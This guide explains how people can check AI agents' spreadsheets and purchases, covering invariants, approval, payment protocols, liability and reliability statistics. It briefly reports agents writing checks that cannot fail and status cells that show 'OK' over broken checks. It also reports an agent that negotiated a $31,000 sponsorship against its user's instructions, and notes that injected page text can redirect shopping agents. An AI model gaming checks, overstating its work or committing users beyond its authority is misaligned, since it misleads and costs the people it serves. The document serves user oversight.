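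An invariant is a relation that must hold in any correct result. In this schedule, interest and principal must add up to the payment every month, the 24 principal parts must add up to $12,000, and the final balance must be zero. If the schedule rounds the payment to whole cents, the balance ends about seven cents below zero, and the lender adjusts the last payment to correct the difference.

Now suppose the agent entered the rate as 5 percent and the spreadsheet calculated the payment from that.

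| | Correct rate (6%) | Wrong rate (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Interest and principal add up to the payment | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of the principal parts | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Final balance | $0 | $0 |
| Monthly payment | $531.85 | $526.46 |
| Interest in the first month | $60.00 | $50.00 |
| Total interest | $764.34 | $634.96 |

The wrong schedule passes every invariant test because the formula finds the payment that brings the balance to zero at whatever rate it is given. Checking the sum of the principal parts is also redundant once the final balance has been checked. Each principal part is the difference between one month's balance and the next, so they always add up to $12,000 minus the final balance.

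Agents also write checks that can't fail. In one MBABench-2.0 task, GPT-6 Astra set a forecast to the average of the past five years and then tested whether it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is true of any average. Poeltl and colleagues also found dozens of workbooks in which the overall status could show "OK" while some of the underlying checks were broken. In one by Grok 4.6, the status cell counted only cells containing the word "FAIL", not those showing error messages. Users therefore can't rely much on a row of green "OK" cells until they have seen what each one compares.

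The user should separately check the rate against the loan agreement, along with the amount, the number of payments and the date of the first one, which takes about a minute. If the agreement states the monthly payment, it is worth comparing too, even when the rates match, because lenders define interest rates in different ways. If the agent treated 6 percent as the yearly rate after compounding, the payment would be $530.99. Poeltl and colleagues describe agents that used simple interest when the instructions asked for the Canadian method of compounding.

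### What invariants can catch

Checking invariants is a good way to find cells that are inconsistent with each other. If the agent had calculated interest at 5 percent but typed in the correct payment of $531.85, the final balance would be about −$136 instead of zero.

An invariant can also test the inputs if one side of it comes from outside the spreadsheet. In a monthly budget, the opening balance plus money in minus money out must equal the closing balance on the bank statement. With an opening balance of €2,140, income of €3,050 and spending of €2,890, the closing balance should be €2,300. If the agent missed an €85 insurance payment, the spreadsheet would show €2,385. This comparison tests every amount for the month, although it can't detect a payment in the wrong category or two mistakes that cancel out.

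Counting rows, as with a list of receipts, is an easier way to check for missing transactions. If the bank's export contains 412 transactions and the spreadsheet has 409, the user can compare the counts for each month to see which months the missing three belong to. The counts can still match if one row is missing and another is duplicated, so it helps to compare the sum of the amounts too.

A row can also be in the spreadsheet but missing from the total. Spreadsheet programs can store an amount as text, for example because it includes a currency code, and the SUM function then skips it. In Excel and Google Sheets, COUNT counts only the cells that contain numbers, while COUNTA counts all cells that aren't empty. If COUNTA gives 412 for the column of amounts and COUNT gives 405, the total leaves out seven transactions.

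### Typed-in numbers and changed inputs

A cell that should contain a formula may contain a typed-in number instead. It looks the same and may be right, but it won't change when the inputs do. A typed-in number can also be inside a formula. If the interest formula contains "0.06", changing the rate at the top of the sheet won't change the interest. Avoiding such numbers is one of the most important criteria in MBABench-2.0.

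The user can find typed-in numbers by clicking on a few cells or by displaying formulas instead of results (Ctrl and the backquote key in Excel and Google Sheets). A plain number then stands out in a column of formulas. Agents are less dependable at this. In the repair tasks of *SpreadsheetBench 2*, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected on average only about 40 percent of the cells affected by numbers typed into formulas.

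Another way is to change one input and predict the effect before looking at the result. It's best to do this on a copy of the file. These are some useful tests for the loan schedule:

| Change | Prediction | What a different result could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Double the loan to $24,000 | The payment doubles to $1,063.69 | The payment is a typed-in number |
| Set the rate to 0% | The payment is $500, with no interest | The rate is typed into a formula, or a formula divides by zero |
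| Set the term to 1 month | The only payment is $12,060 | The rate is wrong |
| Set the term to 36 months | The balance reaches zero in month 36 | The schedule has a fixed number of rows |

The one-month test catches the wrong rate that the invariants missed. A user who knows from the agreement that the rate is 6 percent expects $60 of interest, but the spreadsheet would show a payment of $12,050, which includes only $50 of interest. The expected figure has to come from the agreement or the user's own arithmetic, because a user who changes the term to one month without first working out the answer may find $12,050 reasonable.

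If the agent built exactly 24 rows, the last row would still show about $4,242 unpaid in the 36-month test. This weakness is common. In one long MBABench-2.0 task, 11 of 14 agents built a timeline that had to be extended manually. Claude Fable 5.1, running in one of Anthropic's own products, was the only agent to answer all 130 questions correctly, but its workbook broke when important inputs changed substantially. Such failures may not matter to someone who needs the answer once, but someone who plans to reuse the sheet next year should run these tests before relying on it.

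Extreme values can also be used to test a budget. If the user adds €1,000,000 to the last transaction in a copy of the spreadsheet, total spending should rise by exactly that amount. If it doesn't change, the sum probably leaves out the last row. The same test on a grocery payment shows whether the payment is counted in the grocery category.

These tests show only how the spreadsheet responds to the inputs the user changed. A budget can respond correctly to every change and still count a transfer between the family's own accounts as spending.

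### How many cells to check

Some people check a few cells at random. If a share *f* of the cells is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks include at least one wrong cell is about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Each check misses the wrong cells with probability 1 − *f*, so (1 − *f*)^*n* is the chance that all *n* of them do.

Suppose a spreadsheet has 600 calculated cells and 2 percent of them, or 12 cells, are wrong. Checking 30 cells at random then gives about a 45 percent chance of finding at least one wrong cell. The user would have to check about 149 cells to raise that chance to 95 percent. If only one cell is wrong, 30 checks have a 5 percent chance of finding it, and the user would need 570 checks to reach 95 percent.

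These figures assume that the user recognizes every wrong cell they check. Panko's students, working alone, found only 63 percent of errors. If the user also recognized 63 percent, the chance of finding at least one of the 12 errors in 30 checks would fall from 45 to about 32 percent.

Random checks waste effort because most cells in a spreadsheet are copies of each other. Suppose the 600 cells form 12 columns of 49 rows, with a total below each column. If each column repeats one formula and the totals all work the same way, the sheet has only 13 distinct formulas. Checking each formula once takes less than half as many checks as the random sample and finds more kinds of error.

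| Error | Wrong formulas or entries | Chance that 30 random checks include it | What checking each distinct formula does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A column uses the wrong formula | 49 | 92% | Includes it for certain |
| One total leaves out the last row | 1 | 5% | Includes it, because it differs from the other totals |
| One cell contains a typed-in number | 1 | 5% | Includes it, because it differs from the cells around it |

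To find an inconsistent formula, the user has to notice where the pattern in a column breaks. When the sheet shows formulas instead of results, those in neighboring cells should differ only in their row numbers. Excel can also mark a formula that doesn't match its neighbors with a small triangle in the corner of the cell.

Opening a formula in the last row is better than opening one in the first, because copying can introduce a mistake. Suppose the loan's yearly rate is in cell B2, the number of months is in B3 and the first opening balance is in B8. The formula =B8\*B2/12 gives the right interest for the first month. When the agent copies it down one row, it becomes =B9\*B3/12, which uses the number of months in place of the rate. Writing the reference as $B$2 keeps it from changing when the formula is copied. In the loan schedule, the final balance would reveal this mistake, but a budget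 may have no figure with a known correct value to check against.

Amounts copied from bank statements don't share a formula, so one correct amount is little evidence that the next is correct. For these amounts, comparison with the bank's closing balance is a better check than a random sample, because a single wrong amount among 412 will cause a mismatch.

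## Purchases and payments: approval, limits and refunds

Checking a purchase before payment is more useful than checking it afterward, because a payment can be harder to undo than a wrong formula in a spreadsheet. A user who finds a mistake after paying may only be able to ask for a refund. The seller may refuse, the bank may decide that the user authorized the payment, or a fraudster may already have the money.

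The difference changes F, the term in the cost formula for repairing an error that the check catches. Suppose an agent is about to buy the wrong $200 item for someone who values an hour at $20. If the user notices before paying, having the agent search again takes five minutes of the user's time, worth less than $2. If the user notices afterward, a refund claim might take an hour and have an even chance of success. The average cost is then $20 + 0.5 × $200, or $120.

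The gap is smaller at a shop that accepts returns. It's largest for nonrefundable tickets and payments to fraudsters.

### One purchase, from request to refund

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a particular model of headphones for no more than $150, including delivery. The purchase has six steps, and each can fail in a different way.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong | What the user can check |
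|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user names the model and the limit | The user doesn't mention that the headphones must be new | The request, against a written list of requirements |
| Search | The agent compares shops | It picks a fake shop or a used pair | The seller's own site, found independently |
| Approval | The user agrees to the purchase | The agent's summary leaves out a $5 monthly warranty | Seller, item, quantity and total in the cart |
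| Payment credential | The agent passes on card details | Someone keeps the card number and uses it again | The limits on the card |
| Receipt | The shop confirms the order | The item or amount differs from what the user approved | The order page and card statement |
| Dispute | The user asks for the money back | The bank treats the purchase as authorized | The saved request, approval and receipt |

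An agent may choose a fraudulent shop because it relies on pages that other people control. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, reports that the British scam-detection service Ask Silver found fake copies of British retailers' websites among ChatGPT's recommended shopping results. Bretton Auerbach, a startup founder, told CBS News that an agent could mistake a phishing page, designed to steal card numbers, for a real shop. A page can also contain text written to influence the agent, which may follow it as if it came from the user.

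Someone who reads only the agent's summary is unlikely to notice a fake shop, since the summary will probably name the shop that the page imitates. It's safer to find the retailer's web address independently, such as on an old receipt, and compare it with the one in the cart. For an unfamiliar seller, ConsumerAffairs passes on advice from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to search for the name together with "complaint" or "scam". An "https" address means the connection is encrypted, but fraudulent sites can have one too.

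Even when shops are honest, the agent may not choose purely in the user's interest. The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* reports that retailers are competing to influence what chatbots recommend. The company behind the agent may also earn a higher commission on some products or spend less on computing when the agent considers fewer options. Six large banks raised this concern in a joint paper in September 2026, according to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026). The user can still confirm the price and model of a pair of headphones, but has more reason to doubt the agent's claim that they are the best under $150.

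### Approving an exact purchase

When people shop for themselves, they commit to the purchase by pressing a button. The newsletter Trusted Agents calls this safeguard "crude, but effective" and argues that nothing has replaced it when agents buy things.

An approval step lets the user confirm a purchase before the agent makes it, but how much this protects the user depends on what they approve. "Go ahead and buy the headphones" leaves the shop, the price and any extras to the agent. ConsumerAffairs recommends reviewing the seller, exact item, quantity, total price and payment method. It also helps to check for recurring charges and read the return terms.

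Approval protects the user better if software ties it to those details. Suppose the user approves one pair of headphones from a named shop for $148. If the shop then tries to charge $163, the software blocks the payment and the user has to decide again. Tying approval to the total would also have blocked the overcharge in the simulated airline study by Cao and colleagues.

The details on the approval screen should come from the shop's cart or the payment company. If the agent writes them, the user may approve an inaccurate summary.

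Some services ask for approval much earlier. Reporters at the Utah broadcaster KSL tested an Amazon tool that tracks a product's price and buys the product when the price drops low enough. Early approval works best when the user has chosen the exact product, because only the price and date remain open. With an instruction such as "buy good headphones for under $150", the user approves hundreds of possible purchases without seeing any of them.

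Few people want to give up the final decision. Mastercard's *Encoding trust* reports that one in ten consumers would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a US survey by PYMNTS Intelligence in which 24 percent of respondents were willing to let an agent shop and pay. The surveys asked different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

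### What a signed record proves

A payment company or bank that didn't see the user instruct an agent needs evidence of the instruction. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open set of rules for how agents, shops and payment firms exchange this evidence. American Banker's *What banks need to know about Google's AI agent protocol* reports that AP2 supports cards, real-time bank transfers and stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to the value of ordinary money. Google asked more than 60 companies to help launch it.

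AP2 calls its records mandates. Google's slides for a talk, published by the payments company Worldline, list three:

- A cart mandate is for purchases where the user is present and can approve a particular cart.
- An intent mandate is for purchases where the user is absent and has given the agent conditions in advance.
- A payment mandate is for the card network and the banks.

The records rely on digital signatures. The signer generally creates a signature by combining the exact content of a record with a secret key that only the signer should have. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the signature belongs to that content. If someone changes the total from $148 to $149 after the user has signed, the signature no longer matches.

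A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the user's key gave permission for what the record contains. It can't show that the purchase was wise, that the user read the record carefully or that the record expressed what the user wanted. Here is how a signed record would bear on several problems with the headphones:

| What went wrong | Comparison of the record with the purchase | Effect on a dispute |
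|---|---|---|
| The agent bought a different model from the one in the signed cart | They differ | Helps the user |
| The shop charged more than the signed total | They differ | Helps the user |
| The user approved the wrong model without noticing | They match | Helps the shop or bank |
| The agent bought a poor pair within the user's signed conditions | They match | Helps the shop or bank |
| The user approved a cart from a fake shop | They match | Proves the approval, but the user may still be able to show fraud |

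With an AP2 intent mandate, the agent has to guess which of many permitted products the user would like. Google's slides describe AP2's intent records with the phrase "No AI guesswork", but that is a fair description only when the user signs an exact cart.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol verifies that a legitimate agent is making the purchase on a real instruction from the consumer, according to TechCentral. Visa's *Security and Trust* says shops need this because they have to block malicious bots but lose a sale if they block a customer's agent. Mastercard gives a "critical role" to Verifiable Intent, its scheme for recording what the consumer authorized.

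In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International proposed shared principles for registering and identifying agents. Electronic Payments International reports that each company would still do its own verification and make its own decisions.

Identifying the agent protects against impostors, but it doesn't stop a registered agent from buying the wrong product or show whether the shop is genuine. The Green Sheet points out that most major protocols deal with trust in the buyer, and that trust in the seller has received far less attention. It gives the example of PayPal, which automatically made millions of its existing merchants available to AI shopping services and treated their membership as a sign of legitimacy.

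### Spending caps and restricted cards

A spending cap limits the loss even if nobody notices the error. If the agent can spend only from a prepaid balance of $100, its purchases can't cost the user more than $100. In the cost formula, the cap limits the part of L that consists of payments. If 5 percent of purchases are wrong and each wrong one wastes the whole $100, the average loss is $5 per purchase.

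The cap doesn't make errors less likely. Its main benefit is in the worst case.

Card credentials can carry other limits. Tokenization replaces the card number with a substitute, and the payment company can restrict where and how the substitute works. eCommerceNews Australia reports that Visa is letting Australian banks test agent payments with tokenization, identity checks and transaction controls. Such limits cover different risks:

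| Limit | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| The number works only once | Repeat charges | A wrong first charge |
| The number works at one seller | Use by a thief at other shops | Payment to that seller if it is a fraud |
| At most $100 per purchase | A single large charge | Twelve charges that add up to $1,200 |
| A $100 balance with no automatic top-up | Total payments above $100 | Promises to pay later |

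A single-use card number can stop a subscription from charging the card again, but it doesn't cancel the subscription, and the seller may still claim the money.

The same arithmetic can help the user decide which purchases need approval. Suppose 5 percent of purchases are wrong, reviewing a cart takes two minutes and catches 80 percent of the wrong ones, and correcting an order before payment takes five minutes. The review is then worth the time if a mistake would cost the user more than about $18, which is 55 minutes valued at $20 an hour. The user could let the agent make smaller purchases alone and require approval for those above $18. This also reduces approval fatigue, but the user needs to limit total spending too, because a hundred unapproved purchases of $17 would cost $1,700.

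Advice conflicts on which payment method to use. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, told Kiplinger that users should give the agent a separate checking account with a limited balance. The Federal Trade Commission recommends credit cards for online shopping because they offer protection when a purchase goes wrong. A small balance limits what the user can lose, while a credit card may improve the chance of getting the money back. If the card issuer offers one, a restricted credit card number with a low limit provides both benefits.

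### The Davos sponsorship

A cap on payments can't stop an agent from promising money in a message, as happened to Sebastian Heyneman, the startup founder in the Davos case. The Star's *AI agents* (2026) carries the original New York Times report about him, which has more detail than later versions.

Heyneman asked the agent for the speaking slot one evening in January. While he slept, the agent looked for people connected with the World Economic Forum, texted them and negotiated with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship.

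The Times reports that the agreement went against Heyneman's original instructions but doesn't quote them, so readers can't tell whether he had set a clear spending limit.

He couldn't pay, and the organizers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) just to attend.

A $100 prepaid card would not have prevented the sponsorship, because the agent agreed to it in conversation. The user would have needed control over outgoing messages. Andrew Lee, whose company makes the agent, recommends letting an agent draft any number of emails but requiring it to ask before sending any. For negotiations, that control also has to cover text messages and web forms.

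Lee also told CBS News in April 2026 that his company doesn't recommend using such agents for shopping yet, and that he prefers to control where his own money goes. His caution is notable because he sells an agent, although his product is aimed at businesses.

### Who pays when the agent misunderstood

US federal rules let consumers dispute unauthorized credit card charges and certain billing errors, as KSL explains. For example, a user can report an unauthorized charge if a thief steals a card number from an agent's session and uses it elsewhere, or a billing error if a shop charges twice for one order.

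It's less clear what happens when a user authorizes an agent to buy something, the agent misunderstands, and the shop delivers what the agent ordered. KSL reports that, according to the banks, the user may have to pay. Painter likewise told Kiplinger that if people authorize AI to act, "the banks view it as your responsibility". He sells identity checks, so he has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the problem.

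Visa takes a similar position on who started the payment. Asked about fraud, Irene Auma, its head of risk for Southern and East Africa, said the consumer remains the originating party even when an agent pays, according to TechCentral. She said Visa's existing rules apply and investigators determine liability case by case.

The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, argues that newer kinds of fraud have exposed gaps in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the federal law on electronic payments from bank accounts. It says payments by AI agents may expose more. Its members have a direct interest in how Congress or regulators would fill those gaps.

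GLEIF (2026), a foundation that oversees a global system of identifiers for organizations, argues instead that existing legal frameworks can assign liability for agents' actions. It says people lack a practical way to show what authority they gave an agent. Signed records could help. Such systems might use GLEIF's own identifiers, however, so the foundation may have an interest in this view.

In the UK, Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, takes the view that whoever deploys an agent remains legally responsible for its actions. That doesn't settle who owes a refund, because the deployer could seem to be either the shopper who starts the agent or the company that provides it. The Payments Association, a trade body, surveyed 100 finance and risk managers at online retailers for *Agentic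 commerce in UK retail*, which describes liability as unresolved. The association expects the Financial Conduct Authority's Mills Review to address the question.

### American Express's cover for agent errors

American Express has promised to absorb some of these losses. Luke Gebb, an executive there, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that nobody has worked out how to handle a dispute when the agent, rather than the merchant or cardholder, made the mistake. He said the company would credit the consumer and stand behind the transaction in such cases.

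American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out these conditions:

- The card is a US credit card from one of two named American Express companies.
- The agent is registered with American Express and uses its software kit for developers.
- American Express has received a record of what the cardholder wanted to buy, which the cardholder has authenticated.
- The cardholder has first tried to return the purchase, where that is possible.

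Eligible errors include purchases that differ from the authenticated record. The cover includes the full price and other reasonable charges directly caused by the error.

If the record names one model of headphones and the agent buys another, the user appears to have a good claim after trying to return them. If the user named the wrong model and the agent buys it, the purchase matches the record. Tearsheet's *Micro Case Study* describes a harder case, in which a user asks for a "quiet hotel room under $250" and the agent books one beside a busy street. If the record contains only the price limit, the booking matches it. If the record includes "quiet", someone still has to decide whether the room is too noisy.

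The cover would not have helped Heyneman, whose agent made a promise in messages instead of charging a card. A prepaid account from another company would not qualify either, so a user who chooses one for its low balance gives up this protection.

Cardholders should confirm that American Express's cover is active before relying on it. The company wrote in its April 14, 2026 announcement that it would protect customers "in the future", but Kiplinger describes the protection as already available. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that relatively few people were using agents to make purchases, so the company made the promise before many claims could arise.

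### What six banks propose

On September 22, 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. The paper covers both purchases that the customer approves at the end and purchases that an agent completes alone after an initial instruction. PYMNTS quotes its warning that liability is unclear and that dispute procedures leave out some of the companies involved. The Straits Times reports that the banks also worry about agents asking customers for card details and typing them directly into websites, or steering customers toward payment methods with weaker protection.

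The banks propose five principles: transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability (different companies' systems should work together). Under the transparency principle, an agent should disclose whom it is acting for, how it makes decisions and which options are sponsored. Under choice and interoperability, customers should be able to use the agent and payment method they prefer without unjustified restrictions.

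The most important proposal for refunds is that liability should depend on where the risk or error entered the transaction. If an agent is buying headphones, for example, the shop might pay if it sends the wrong box, and the agent's provider might pay if the agent orders the wrong model. Liability would be harder to assign if the user made a vague request and the agent guessed wrong, because both contributed to the error.

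The proposal would also suit the banks, since it could move costs to technology companies. InfoCom reports that merchants similarly fear more chargebacks (where a bank takes a payment back from the shop) for mistakes they didn't make.

The banks also want records of the customer's instructions, identity and intention that investigators can use in disputes. These records can contain private information, such as why someone wanted a product. The paper therefore proposes that each company see only the data it needs and ask for consent before using or sharing more.

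None of this gives customers a right to a refund yet. The principles are voluntary and, according to InfoCom, have no timetable. The banks plan a second paper on how to put the principles into practice, according to The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles*. Pizzolato (2026) writes in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that payment companies and financial technology firms are already moving ahead.

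### Making a claim

If an agent buys the wrong thing, the user should first disconnect it from the payment account so that it can't buy anything else. Kiplinger advises contacting the bank quickly, disputing the charge in writing and taking screenshots of all transactions. ConsumerAffairs recommends reaching the bank through its official app or a verified phone number, and keeping the original instructions, spending limits and approvals along with the receipt.

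The user should tell the bank accurately what they authorized and what the agent did. "I never bought this" is misleading if the user gave the agent permission to shop. "I approved one pair for $148, and the agent ordered two for $296" describes an error that the bank can check against the records.

A return is often simpler than a dispute. If the shop accepts unwanted goods within 30 days, the user doesn't have to prove who made the mistake. The return policy is therefore worth reading before approving the purchase, while the user can still choose another shop.

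## What past success says about the next task

After an agent has made twenty purchases without a mistake, its user may wonder whether to keep reviewing every cart. A good record can justify checking less, but it has to be much longer when a mistake is expensive. It is also mainly evidence about how the agent will do on similar tasks.

### Visa's shopping test

Visa (2026) published its Agentic Commerce Benchmark on November 5. It tests how well AI models choose a product for a customer who doesn't mention everything they need. Visa ran each of 22 models three times on each of 15 shopping scenarios, such as buying a TV or a laptop, for a total of 990 attempts.

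*AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes a test in which a model shops for a customer played by another AI agent. In one scenario, the customer wants a new TV and mentions a brand that a relative recommended. The model has to ask questions to learn the customer's budget, the video formats the TV must support and the gaming features it needs. An attempt passes only if the model uncovers every requirement and then makes the right decision, which is to buy nothing if no product is suitable.

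The models passed 57.2 percent of attempts. Roberts reports that a Gemini agent and a Muse agent tied for first with 82 percent, a Claude agent came third with 76 percent, and an OpenAI agent came sixth with 64 percent.

Visa's Taiwanese release, reported in udn's *Visa 首創「AI 智慧購物評測」 測試通過率平均僅有五成*, has slightly different figures:

| | US release | Taiwanese release |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts passed | 57.2% | 56.6% |
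| Best model | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Worst model | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| Five models that uncovered the most requirements | 70.2% | 68% |
| Five models that uncovered the fewest | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Five most expensive models | 67.1% | 65% |
| Five cheapest models | 50.2% | 50% |
| All three attempts at a scenario passed | 34.2% | 33% |
| Failed attempts that ended in a purchase | 54% | 53% |

The difference in the overall pass rate amounts to about six attempts and doesn't affect the conclusions below, which use the US figures.

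In about 23 percent of all attempts, the model bought a product but failed the test (54 percent of the 42.8 percent of attempts that failed). Some of these products may still have suited the customer, because a model also failed if it bought the right TV without asking enough questions.

Visa has a commercial interest here, as it does with its Trust Index. Its release presents its AI shopping services as a response to low consumer trust, but those services wouldn't help a model that never asks about the budget. The results also fit poorly with what Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, wrote on Visa's website two months earlier, that "AI can find products and navigate digital commerce quite well today". The benchmark doesn't yet cover checkout or payment, which Visa plans to add.

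### Why a record on one task says less about another

If every attempt had the same independent 57.2 percent chance of passing, all three attempts at a scenario would pass 18.7 percent of the time (0.572³). All three actually passed 34.2 percent of the time, so some combinations of model and scenario passed much more reliably than others.

Differences between the models can't explain all of this. If the models had differed as much as possible, about half would have passed 82.2 percent of attempts at every scenario and the rest 28.9 percent. All three attempts would then have passed about 31 percent of the time, which is still below the observed rate, and the real scores were less extreme. Some scenarios must therefore have been easier than others for the same model. So if a user's agent has chosen several TVs well, that is weaker evidence about how it will choose a laptop than about how it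 will choose another TV.

PYMNTS's *Commerce Test Shows Where AI Agents Break Down* describes a similar pattern in work for online merchants. Alibaba.com gave 13 models 107 real tasks, and the best, Claude Opus 5, finished 61.7 percent of them. The agents had the most trouble with return disputes, multi-stage shipping routes and the full cost of imported goods. A merchant who had seen an agent do well on simpler jobs could easily have overestimated how well it would handle these.

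An agent that has succeeded at a task can still fail the same task later. Fitting a beta distribution, a standard way to describe how success rates vary, to Visa's two figures gives a rough estimate of the risk. On that assumption, the chance that a model will pass a given scenario is 57 percent on the first attempt, about 74 percent after one pass, and about 81 percent after two, so roughly one in five third attempts would still fail after two passes.

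### At least once or every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced a measure of this kind of consistency called pass^k. It is the chance that all *k* independent attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks. Researchers who test programming models often use pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

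The estimate of pass^k for a task is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. For example, suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts. There are 56 ways to choose three of those attempts, and 20 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 36 percent. But pass@3 is 100 percent, because only two attempts failed and any three must include a success.

Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, the best model they tested, succeeded in about 61 percent of attempts at tasks for an online shop, but would have succeeded eight times in a row on fewer than 25 percent of the tasks. If the attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard, that second figure would have been only 2 percent, so successes clustered here too.

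The right measure depends on what the user does with the results. Someone looking for a hotel can have an agent run the search three times and keep the best result, as long as they can recognize a good one, but someone who lets an agent place a grocery order every week needs every order to be right. If each order independently has a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance of a full year without an error is about 7 percent. At 99 percent per order, the chance is about 59 percent.

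### Newer models and different wording

Models newer than GPT-4o are still inconsistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on every task. The tasks were 165 assistant jobs that involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The study left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them.

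They scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes out of five give only 0.36. Giving full marks to an agent that always fails makes sense for users, who can learn not to give it that task.

Consistency was low for all the models. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task. Accuracy rose considerably over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score, which covers consistency, robustness and how well the models predict their own success, improved only moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the assistant tasks. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

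Rewording a request can also change the result. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways that kept its meaning, as a customer might say "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Most models still performed well when tools failed, but many did worse with some of the new wordings. Users are therefore better off saving a request that works and reusing it, changing only details such as the date. This also makes the agent's record a better guide to the next attempt.

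### What a clean record rules out

A user can work out how much a run of successes proves. If an agent makes an error with probability *p* on each task, the chance that *n* tasks in a row contain no error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 20 tasks without an error, the error rate is below about 14 percent with 95 percent confidence. This means that if the true rate were higher, fewer than one user in twenty would see 20 tasks without an error. The true rate may be much lower, but the record alone can't show that.

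The calculation counts only errors the user would have noticed. If the user would notice half of them, the limit doubles:

| Tasks without a noticed error | Limit if the user notices every error | Limit if the user notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 90% |
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 20 | 14% | 28% |
| 50 | 6% | 12% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |

Assuming that people notice half of an agent's errors is realistic, since people reviewing answers in one of the Magentic-UI studies missed 11 of the 24 wrong ones. People almost never notice some errors, such as missing a cheaper flight, so a hundred trips without complaint are no evidence that the agent finds the cheapest flights.

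A short record of success is also weak evidence that an agent will avoid rare disasters. If an agent made one in every 500 purchases from a fake shop, it would still have a 96 percent chance of avoiding fake shops in its first 20.

One error in 20 tasks raises the upper limit on the agent's likely error rate from 14 to about 22 percent, but the earlier successes still count as evidence.

### When the agent or the task changes

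The bound assumes that the error rate was the same throughout the record and will be the same next time. That requires similar tasks and an agent that hasn't changed.

A model update can suddenly break the second condition. The new model may be better on average and still fail at something the old one did well, such as noticing that a fare excludes a cabin bag. The developer may also have changed the agent's tools or instructions. Even without an update, an agent may start misreading an airline's booking page after the airline redesigns it.

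It is safest to restart the count after an update. The old record is still a reason to expect good work, especially if the new model is closely related, but the 3/*n* calculation no longer applies.

Users can also keep a few old requests with known answers and run them again after an update, without letting the agent buy or send anything. This can reveal a large drop in quality but will probably miss a small one. Five tests have a 92 percent chance of revealing at least one error if the new model gets 40 percent of such tasks wrong, but only a 23 percent chance if it gets 5 percent wrong.

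### How people loosen supervision

Some of the best evidence on how people supervise agents as they gain experience comes from programming. In February 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which looked at how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. Experienced users more often let the agent act without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often.

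According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, compared with more than 40 percent for those with at least 750 sessions. The interruption rate also rose, from 5 percent after about ten sessions to around 9 percent among experienced users.

Growing trust may explain only part of the change. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, cautions that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default. Some users may have wanted more automation from the start and only later learned how to turn it on. Others may have had bad experiences and stopped using the agent before reaching 750 sessions, which would leave the more satisfied users in the experienced group.

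The experienced users seem to have changed how they supervise the agent rather than stopped supervising it. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, they interrupt more often when something seems unusual. That approach works less well for personal tasks, where many errors look ordinary. Someone who lets an agent pay for a ticket may also have no time to interrupt, whereas a programmer can stop a long job halfway and undo the changes.

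These figures don't show whether the users who relaxed their supervision had good reason to. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, more experienced people trusted the agent more, but their trust was no better calibrated.

### How long a record has to be

By the cost formula, a check is worth doing only while *p* × *d* × (*L* − *F*) is more than *C*. Replacing the error rate *p* with the 3/*n* bound gives the number of clean tasks needed before the user can skip the check:

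*n* ≈ 3 × *d* × (*L* − *F*) / *C*

The table uses the earlier example of a cart review, which takes two minutes (*C*) and catches 80 percent of errors (*d*), with a correction taking five minutes (*F*). It values time at $20 an hour and assumes that the user would eventually have noticed every error in the record.

| Purchase | Loss from an error (*L*) | Clean purchases needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10 of household supplies that aren't worth returning | 30 minutes | 30 |
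| $150 headphones with free returns | 45 minutes | 48 |
| A $150 nonrefundable ticket | 450 minutes | About 530 |
| A $1,500 nonrefundable holiday | 4,500 minutes | About 5,400 |

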